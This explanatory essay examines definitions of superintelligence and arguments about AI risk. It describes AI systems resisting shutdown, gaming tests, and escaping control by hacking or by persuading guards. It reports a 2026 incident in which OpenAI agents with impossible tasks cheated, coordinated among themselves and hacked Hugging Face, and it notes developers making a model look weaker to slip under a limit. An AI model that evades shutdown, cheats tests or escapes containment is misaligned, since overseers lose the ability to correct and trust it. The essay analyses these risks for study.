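Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, call the measure hypothetical and don't try to calculate it. They use it to support a picture of intelligence as a continuum, with AGI partway along it and superintelligence much further on. If this picture is right, they need only a large gap in score between AGI and superintelligence, not an exact threshold for either.

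AIXI, a theoretical agent from Hutter's earlier work, gets the highest possible score by definition. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Genewein and colleagues expect increasingly powerful superintelligences to approach AIXI without ever reaching it.

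AIXI shows that the theory has no natural stopping point at human level, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether a particular system has passed that level, because nobody knows the Legg–Hutter score of a person, let alone of a large group of experts. A system could also move up the continuum by getting better at unimportant puzzles, without getting any closer to superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it in words.

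One suggested fix is to keep only tasks of human interest, but this would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A softer version would instead make the other tasks less probable, in effect by choosing a reference machine on which the tasks people care about have short programs.

Genewein and colleagues also explain when breadth gives AIXI an advantage. AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with a language model's design and training method, not with a model already trained on much of the internet. A more specialised method could beat AIXI on any particular benchmark. AIXI is certain to win only if the set of tasks is broad enough and both methods have the same training data.

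They add that the score may rise smoothly with computing power while a real system's abilities rise unevenly. A single average hides this unevenness, because a system that excels in a few domains can have the same score as one that is mediocre in all of them.

### A separate number for generality

Researchers linked to CSER have helped develop a metric that separates a system's breadth from its strength. CSER's AI page lists the paper, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), by José Hernández-Orallo, Bao Sheng Loe, Lucy Cheke, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They take general intelligence to mean success at all tasks up to a certain level of difficulty, since any agent with limited resources will fail at some tasks.

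The metric requires a set of tasks, a difficulty h for each task and the agent's results. The function ψ(h) is the share of tasks at difficulty h that the agent gets right. It usually starts near 100% for very easy tasks and falls to zero for very hard ones. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on how sharply the curve falls. The spread, S, is a kind of standard deviation, and generality, Γ, is its inverse:

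S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

An agent that succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality. An agent that fails many easy tasks but succeeds at some very hard ones has a large spread and low generality.

Here are two invented systems with the same capability:

| Difficulty | System A succeeds at | System B succeeds at |
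|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Above 10 | 0% | 0% |

A's capability is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, and B's is 10 × 0.5 = 5. For A, the integral of h ψ(h) is 13, so the spread is √(26 − 25) = 1 and the generality is 1. For B, the integral is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and the generality is 0.2. The systems are equally capable, but A is five times as general.

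Suppose half the tasks at each difficulty are mathematical and half involve language, and B solves all the mathematics tasks up to difficulty 10 but none of the language tasks. B is then much better than A at mathematics. But B would have the same capability and generality if it solved a random half of the tasks in each domain up to that difficulty. The metric can't distinguish a specialist from an unreliable all-rounder, so anyone who wants to know how many domains a system is good at still has to look at its results in each one.

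An advantage of the metric is that it describes a single agent without reference to other test-takers. A percentile depends on other test-takers' scores, and the "general factor" that psychologists study in humans is a pattern across a population, in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to individuals and groups of humans, other animals and AI systems, using several cognitive and perceptual tests. They found that an agent could be highly capable but very specialised, or general but less capable. Among groups of high capability, they rarely saw diminishing returns in generality.

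These results support keeping "how broad" and "how much better" as separate parts of a definition of superintelligence. They are weaker evidence about whether a very advanced AI would be general in the everyday sense, because a test measures generality only across the tasks it includes. For example, a chess program could be almost perfectly general on a test made up entirely of chess problems.

The metric also depends heavily on how the researcher measures difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge. If difficulty is the share of people who fail a task, multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head is extremely hard and recognising a cup is trivial, so a machine that could multiply but not recognise cups would have low generality. If difficulty is the number of steps a computer needs, multiplication may be the easier task, and the same machine would look more general. Using human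 failure rates also brings back the human baseline that the metric otherwise avoids.

### Generality, capability and control in a toy world

John Burden and Hernández-Orallo applied these ideas to safety in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (2020). They argue that discussions of AI safety tend to use sharp contrasts, such as between specialised and general AI, or between the short-term hazards of limited systems and the long-term risks of superintelligence. They propose treating generality, capability and control as quantities that can each take any value. Control is a system's influence over its environment and itself.

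This approach gives no special importance to the point where superintelligence begins. A regulator using it could require stronger safeguards as a system moved up any of the three scales, rather than waiting for it to outperform people in most domains. Two systems with equal generality and capability might also need different treatment, for example if one only answered questions and the other ran a power station.

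Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate their proposal with simple agents in a toy scenario that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A toy world suits this purpose because its designers, unlike a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people, know every task, can give each one a difficulty and can observe everything an agent does to its surroundings.

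The example shows that researchers can define and calculate all three quantities for the same agent. It can't establish that broader systems are generally more dangerous, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo present the work as a position paper with an illustration, not as a test of that claim. Some of the most worrying failures, such as an agent lying to its overseers or copying itself to another computer, can't happen in a small simulated world that has no overseers or other computers.

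A stronger test would hold capability fixed, vary generality and count the accidents in many environments. Even then, the result might depend on how the designers set the rewards. If a broad agent caused more accidents only because its environment contained more breakable objects, the finding might not apply to AI that people use for office work.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is a simpler measure that AI developers could consider as a basis for limits on their own work. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

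In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when it does this with text it has not seen before, so a lower score is better. To calculate it, a researcher averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is called the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and perplexity is its exponential. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2.

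According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, which may seem a small improvement for such a large change in ability. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

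Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to compress, or equivalently predict, a very large body of data. The theory behind AIXI also relies on an extremely good predictor. Pachocki's argument gives some reason to treat perplexity as indirect evidence of breadth, because a model that predicts the next line of a proof or a contract must have picked up some mathematics or law.

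How well pretraining loss measures breadth depends on the text used to test the model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase. A model could improve at predicting that code without getting any better at law. Text from many fields would test breadth better, but somebody would have to decide how much of each field to include.

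Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

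Even an accurate perplexity score can't show what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Two developers who agreed to stop at 0.70 would not know whether a model at 0.71 could already beat people in most domains.

Comparing models from different developers is also difficult, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 90 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60, so the second model looks better although both predict the passage equally well. Taylor and McCoy propose a correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. A correction would not be enough if the developers also used different test texts. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic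 Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published his company's loss curve and a critique of the proposal in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers need shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

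First, perplexity doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

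Anthropic supplied these scores for a competitor's models, but OpenAI's published figures follow a similar pattern. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the first drawback counts mainly against using loss alone. Perplexity could still give early warning, because a developer can measure it before the second stage of training begins.

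Kaplan's second objection, that perplexity is easy to game, is harder to answer. Under a limit, companies would want a model to look worse than it is, the opposite of how they usually cheat on tests. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan says a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. If the test used code, for example, a company might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. An inspector who saw only the loss would have trouble telling that model from a weaker one.

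Limiting only pretraining could also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could spend a pause looking for better ways to train models and then make a larger jump once the limit rose. However, a pause would also give researchers more time to improve monitoring, which is the purpose of the proposal.

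Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability still requires someone to choose and weight a set of tests. The other two concern particular abilities, and a model could be alarmingly good at either without outperforming people in most domains.

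## Why would superiority across domains make an AI more dangerous?

The abilities to evade monitoring and to speed up AI research also matter in the best-known argument that a broadly superior AI would be dangerous. Good, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares each contributed parts of the argument. Its full form has seven premises:

1. Humans dominate other species because they are better at thinking in general, not because of any one skill.
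2. An AI that outperformed humans across virtually all domains would have a similar advantage over humans, including in strategy, persuasion, research and computer security.
3. Such a system could use its strength in one domain to get around an obstacle in another.
4. Designing AI is itself a domain, so the system could build better systems, and its lead might grow quickly.
5. A system this capable could have almost any goal.
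6. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gain resources and to prevent people from turning it off.
7. If its goals conflicted with ours, people could not reliably correct it.

If all seven premises are true, people might have no way to undo the mistake of giving such a system the wrong goals. Not everyone who worries about AI accepts every premise, and some versions of the argument leave out self-improvement.

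### Why humans decide what happens to gorillas

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions about forests, hunting and conservation. Price made the same comparison when he introduced CSER in 2012. People control the gorillas' habitat through a mixture of tools, trade, planning and law, rather than through any single talent.

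The comparison with gorillas is worrying only if machines can far surpass humans in intelligence, as humans surpass gorillas. MIRI gives a biological reason to think they can. The human birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking, which limited how large a brain people could evolve. Computers have no such limit, so the best human brain is unlikely to be close to the best possible mind.

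In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human power comes from technology rather than from the intelligence of individual brains. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not dominate the local gorillas. For most of the roughly 300,000 years that people have existed, they had much the same brains as today but far less control over their surroundings.

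This is a good objection to a simple ranking of species by brainpower. It matters less for AI, because a new system can learn from most of what people have written and can use their tools from the start. But it does mean that, to dominate people as people dominate gorillas, an AI would have to outperform a civilisation with its technology and institutions, not just its cleverest member. That is a reason to define superintelligence against a collective baseline, such as the ten-year expert group that Genewein and colleagues describe.

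### The abilities that confer power

Bostrom's 2014 book names six "cognitive superpowers", which are abilities that could help an AI gain power if it greatly exceeded people at them.

| Ability | What it could help an AI do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve itself or design a better successor |
| Strategy | Plan for distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit supporters, or persuade its guards to let it out |
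| Hacking | Steal money and computing power, or escape from a secure computer |
| Technology research | Invent weapons or surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy services and influence |

Bostrom expected a full superintelligence to have all six. He also pointed out that a system with only the first might use it to acquire the other five.

Breadth is dangerous partly because these abilities can substitute for one another, so a security team may achieve little by blocking only one. An AI on a computer with no internet connection can't hack its way out, but it might persuade an employee to connect it. If it couldn't steal money, it might earn some, and if it had no robots, it could pay people to do physical work.

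Suppose an AI has five independent ways to get out of a secure facility, and each has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A narrow system with only one of these routes would have a 20% chance. (The numbers are invented, and the real routes would not be independent, because a well-run facility is probably good at blocking all of them.)

But some plans need several abilities at once, so a single weakness can ruin them. If taking over a power grid required five different skills and the AI had an 80% chance of success with each, the whole plan would have about a 33% chance. If its chance with one of those skills were only 10%, the plan's chance would fall to 4%. A system with a serious weakness is therefore much less dangerous when a plan needs all of the abilities than when any one of them would be enough. Getting out of a box is probably closer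 to the second case, while keeping control of a country for years is closer to the first.

### Is a system that leads in most domains dangerous?

The argument concerns a system that is superior in "virtually all" domains, and it is weaker for one that is superior only in "most". Suppose there are twenty domains, including Bostrom's six. A system that beat every human in the other fourteen, such as translation, medical diagnosis and music, but was mediocre at the six would outperform humans in 70% of domains. That counts as "most", but the system would have few ways of taking control of anything. A system that beat everyone at the six and was mediocre at the rest would be far more worrying, even though it would lead in only 30% of domains and so fail every definition that requires "most".

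The first system is unlikely to exist in such a pure form, because whatever makes an AI excellent at diagnosis and translation probably makes it fairly good at planning and persuasion too. Superiority in most domains is therefore some evidence that a system has the dangerous abilities, but testing for them directly is a better way to find out.

A system that outperforms humans in "virtually all" domains has, by definition, most or all of the abilities that confer power, because a system that was poor at strategy, persuasion, research and security would have too many exceptions to qualify. But this strict definition means the argument covers fewer systems. Showing that such a superintelligence would be dangerous does not show the same about a system that outperforms humans in 70% of domains.

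Burden and colleagues, in the 2023 chapter by CSER researchers and others, go further and say that many of the problems writers identified before 2014 seemed intractable partly because of the definition of superintelligence. If a system can "outsmart humanity at every turn", they ask, how can people ever win?

This doesn't follow from Bostrom's 1998 definition, which they quote, because that definition compares a system only with individuals. "Every turn" also rules out the occasional weak field that his "practically every" allows.

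Outsmarting people doesn't guarantee beating them, either. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program, which we can expect to win even though we can't predict its moves. This is a good reply to people who demand to know exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and the strongest program would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only its king and pawns. People currently control the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. How much intelligence an AI would need to overcome that advantage is an open question that the definition of superintelligence doesn't settle.

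Treating the remark as the definition of superintelligence would make it true. People could not control a system that by definition outwits them every time, so the last premise would need almost no further support. But it would then be much harder to show that anyone could build such a system. Evidence that AI had beaten the best human in each field separately would not be enough.

### Self-improvement and a decisive lead

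An AI that doesn't start with a decisive advantage might acquire one by improving itself. This was Good's reason for expecting an intelligence explosion. Harris explains in *Summary* that a system that has improved itself once is better equipped to do so again, and might repeat this many times.

Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it, which he called optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement also increases the effort, so growth accelerates unless the difficulty rises at least as fast.

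The speed matters because it affects whether one project could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI systems double in ability every month, the leader's systems are 64 times as capable as the rival's. If they double every two years, the leader's are only 19% more capable, which would rarely be enough for domination.

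A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over every rival, including other AIs, whereas superintelligence is defined by comparison only with humans. If ten companies built equally capable superintelligences at the same time, none of the systems would have a decisive advantage. They might keep one another in check, but Burden and colleagues point out that AIs that have similar goals or are good at cooperating could pool their resources, and each would then need less ability to take control.

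In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that supporters of this hypothesis rely on assumptions about growth that they have not justified.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that research has bottlenecks. An AI that could design experiments a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the slowest ones to finish. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear improvement in fields such as chess and weather forecasting.

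The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by assuming that each increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that this is close to what a supporter needs to prove. The outcome depends heavily on this assumption. If every round of self-improvement makes a system 10% more capable, it is more than 100 times as capable after 50 rounds. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves each round, the system never becomes more than about 21% more capable than it was at the start.

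Thorstad was right that nobody had established which pattern applies to AI. Some newer evidence points against steadily diminishing returns, notably Cotra and Denain's finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026. But that finding rests on less than a year of data on one measure at one company, and the claim Thorstad criticizes is about sustained growth over a much larger range.

The argument can hold without an intelligence explosion. Burden and colleagues accept that sudden jumps are historically rare, because a new technology usually follows a slightly worse version. But they cite several plausible scenarios in which progress is gradual and misaligned AI still ends in catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also describes a slow route, in which superhuman AI comes to control the future by accumulating resources that its intelligence makes easier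 to get. If Thorstad is right, people would have more time to notice problems and one system would be less likely to dominate the rest, but this would not show that a broadly superior AI was safe once it existed.

### Why its goals might conflict with ours

The argument so far is only about ability, and a very capable system with the right goals could be extremely useful. Two further claims explain why its goals might be harmful.

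The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. His best-known example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. Giving it a modest target might not help. Burden and colleagues describe a version that has to make only a million paperclips and then shut down. Because it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, it turns the planet into a machine for recounting them.

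The second is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have the same intermediate aims. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed several of these aims, including staying in existence, acquiring resources, self-improvement and keeping one's goals unchanged. A system designed to make paperclips and one designed to cure cancer would both fail if somebody turned them off, so each has a reason to prevent it.

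Programming a system to accept being turned off is harder than it sounds. Soares and his co-authors examined an AI that maximises a numerical score and has an off switch. Suppose the system expects a score of 10 if it keeps working. If being off is worth 2, it will try to protect itself from the switch. If being off is worth 15, it will try to make people press the switch. Setting the value at exactly 10 removes both incentives but encourages gambling. A bet with an even chance of scoring 20 or 0 is worth 10 on average, but if the system can get itself turned off after losing, it scores 10 instead of 0, which raises the bet's average to 15. None of these three settings makes the system corrigible, which is the term researchers use for a system that its overseers can easily correct.

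This reasoning applies even to a program with a single skill. Its goals could give it a reason to resist being turned off, but it would have few ways of doing so. A system with broader abilities would have more ways to resist, and so a better chance of succeeding.

A common objection is that orthogonality shows only that an AI could have hostile goals, not that it probably will. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people slip from the first claim to the second, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Burden and colleagues report that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made a similar point about instrumental convergence. There are many ways to design an aeroplane with at least one window open and only one way with all of them closed, but aeroplanes fly with their windows closed because engineers don't choose designs at random.

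This is a strong objection to arguments that only count possible goals. It is less reassuring about today's AI, because developers don't choose a system's goals as directly as engineers choose windows. They reward behaviour that looks good during training, and a system might behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly later. Burden and colleagues also worry that AI could become good at deception fairly suddenly, leaving developers little chance to learn from clumsier attempts.

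The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, changed his mind about whether AI has wants. In January 2025, his main argument against extinction risk was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it had any. By October 2026, he put the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%", according to Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*. Gowers uses "wants" to mean outward behaviour that it is reasonable to interpret as pursuing an aim, not feelings.

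His main evidence is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test, and the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The company had trained the agents to be very persistent, so those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One of them used a shared software store to ask the others for help, and about 1,200 agents joined the message board that grew out of this request.

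As Cheung summarises it, Gowers breaks the risk of extinction into three parts:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

W stands for AI having wants in this sense, K for one of those wants being human extinction, and A for AI having the means to bring it about. If W is practically certain, the risk depends on K and A. If K were 20% and A were 50%, both invented figures, the risk would be 10%. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that AI has wants, but much weaker evidence that it wants human extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test. The definition of superintelligence matters mainly for whether AI would have the means to cause extinction.

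K also seems too narrow, because an AI could cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing something else, much as people endanger gorillas. A better second step would be that AI wants something incompatible with human survival. That is more likely than AI wanting to kill people, and it includes that case.

Gowers says he is far too uncertain to try to persuade readers of a particular probability. Burden and colleagues cite an estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, calculated by multiplying a similar but longer chain of probabilities. Such estimates are very sensitive to their inputs, because doubling any one probability in the chain doubles the result.

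### Would a superintelligence see that its goals were wrong?

Orthogonality seems odd to people who think a really intelligent being would notice that turning everyone into paperclips is a terrible idea. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this reaction into an objection to the whole argument, which they say uses "intelligence" in two senses.

General intelligence is what humans have, and a superintelligence would have more of it. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept that a system with superhuman general intelligence could escape human control, and that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they think the first claim is true only of general intelligence and the second only of instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the two claims don't combine to show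 that superintelligence is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon's main example is a greatly improved version of AlphaGo. The existing program is superhuman at winning at Go but has no information about the world beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. People who step outside a game sometimes question the goal itself. An adult playing against a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't the point. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that an AI could think of bribery but couldn't think that some things matter more than Go.

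The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could have that thought but would probably reject it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard switching would usually be a mistake. A superintelligence could therefore reflect on its goals as deeply as any philosopher and still keep them.

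Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopted a new goal, and promised 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the maximiser would agree, but for the sake of paperclips. He concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and says he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

Häggström's reply seems right about a system that judges everything by one fixed goal. People don't work like that, and it is unclear whether advanced AI would, as Burden and colleagues point out. A system with several vague, conflicting aims might well revise them after reflection. The new aims could be better or worse for people, so the revision would make the system's behaviour less predictable without making it safe.

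Part of the dispute is about ethics. If there are objective moral truths, and if understanding them is enough to motivate any rational being, then a superintelligence's intelligence alone might make it good. Both conditions are controversial, and Häggström leaves the first unsettled. Even if both hold, people might not like the result. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse that view.

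Müller and Cannon's objection relies on ethics being one of the domains in which a superintelligence outperforms people. But Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, as does "most", so a superintelligence could be hopeless at ethics. Even a system that excelled at ethical reasoning might not act ethically, just as a lawyer can know the law well and still break it.

Müller and Cannon think highly capable instrumental systems could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people design or use them badly.

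### Capability is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument fails earlier, when it moves from what a system can do to what it controls. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it harder to think clearly about advanced AI. They prefer to separate capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A brilliant general without an army, for example, is highly capable but has little power.

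*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, identifies this as the central disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that more capable models will inevitably be more powerful, so they focus on keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent capability from turning into power, mainly through institutions, incentives and regulation. Kapoor similarly argued in a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices.

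A list of the domains where an AI outperforms humans isn't enough to measure how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on what the AI is used to do. Two copies of the same model have the same capabilities, but one may be answering homework questions while the other manages a bank's payments.

It is harder to maintain for hacking and persuasion, because both aim to get access or cooperation that nobody has offered. Hugging Face did not choose to give OpenAI's agents access to its systems. The agents got it through their own skill, although OpenAI had chosen to run them and had failed to contain them. Temporary access to one company's computers is also far from lasting control over a society, so the incident only partly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor.

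People may also hand power to AI voluntarily. A company whose rivals let AI make purchasing decisions within seconds will find it expensive to keep a human in charge of every order, and an army may face the same pressure. These choices are human and institutional, as Kapoor says, but competition can make them hard to avoid. An AI with one skill would create this pressure in only a few jobs, but superiority in virtually every domain would extend it to virtually all of them.

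Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to be superior in every domain that matters. In 2025 they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes them as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They therefore disagree with Bostrom both about whether an AI could ever have all six of his superpowers and about what would happen if one did.

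*AI as Normal Technology* recommends controls including auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. These can work even against a system cleverer than the people who run it. A computer with no network connection can't send messages over the internet, however intelligent its software is. Whether the controls would be enough depends mostly on how easily an AI can substitute one ability for another. An AI that can't reach the network can still talk to its users, and they have to act on some of what it tells them for it to be useful.

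## Can AI cause a catastrophe without being superior in most domains?

An AI system probably doesn't have to outperform humans across most domains to cause a catastrophe. It might be far better than people at a few critical tasks, or no better than people but present in enormous numbers. Several limited systems might together do what none could do alone. People might also gradually lose control of their own institutions without any AI seizing control. Each possibility lacks a different part of the definition of superintelligence, though some still require AI that is good at a wide range of tasks.

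### Strength in a few critical domains

The requirement that AI outperform humans across most domains is the easiest part of the definition to drop. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The list resembles Bostrom's six superpowers, but a system needs only some of these abilities to meet Carlsmith's standard. Carlsmith says explicitly that the danger doesn't require AGI or superintelligence.

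The systems Carlsmith describes need two other properties. They must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they must understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. AlphaGo has the first property but not the second, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith therefore still requires some breadth of knowledge. A system that knew nothing about companies, governments or off switches couldn't plan to get around them, however good it was at hacking.

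Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise, partly because the tasks that grant power change as society and technology change. He also set it low on purpose, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. He knows of no good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. If he is right, outperforming humans in most domains is not such a threshold either.

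Burden and colleagues cite Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He thought there was about a 65% chance that systems with all three properties would be feasible by then, which implies roughly an 8% chance of catastrophe if they are. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A recent case in cryptography illustrates how much can depend on one field. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say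 their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that cryptography isn't about to collapse.

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates, so an AI that could break enough of it would meet Carlsmith's criterion even if it were mediocre at law, medicine and music. But the case is only partial evidence that a narrow system could be this dangerous, because the companies don't describe their models as narrow, and whatever made them good at this kind of mathematics may have made them good at many other things.

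People also decided what to do with the results. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and moved their own switch to the newer standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A criminal group with the same findings would have acted differently. The harm from such a discovery depends mainly on who makes it first and how quickly everyone else replaces the vulnerable systems, and hardly at all on how many other domains the AI has mastered.

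Breadth still makes some catastrophes more likely. Burden and colleagues expect existential risks to come more often from future systems that are both more general and more capable. An AI trying to escape human control would benefit from several abilities to fall back on, but a person who uses AI as a weapon can supply whatever abilities the AI lacks.

### Many systems that only equal people

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He assumes that they would want to and doesn't discuss why.

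His argument depends on AI systems taking far more computing power to develop than to run as a single copy. If training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the developer could then use the training computers to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

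The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If a human-level system needed 1,000 times as much to think through hard problems, the same computers would support only 300,000 copies. That is comparable to the workforce of a very large company rather than to humanity as a whole.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. A system could have all of them without being better than a person at any particular task.

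| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds |
| Speed of thought | More computing power lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once |
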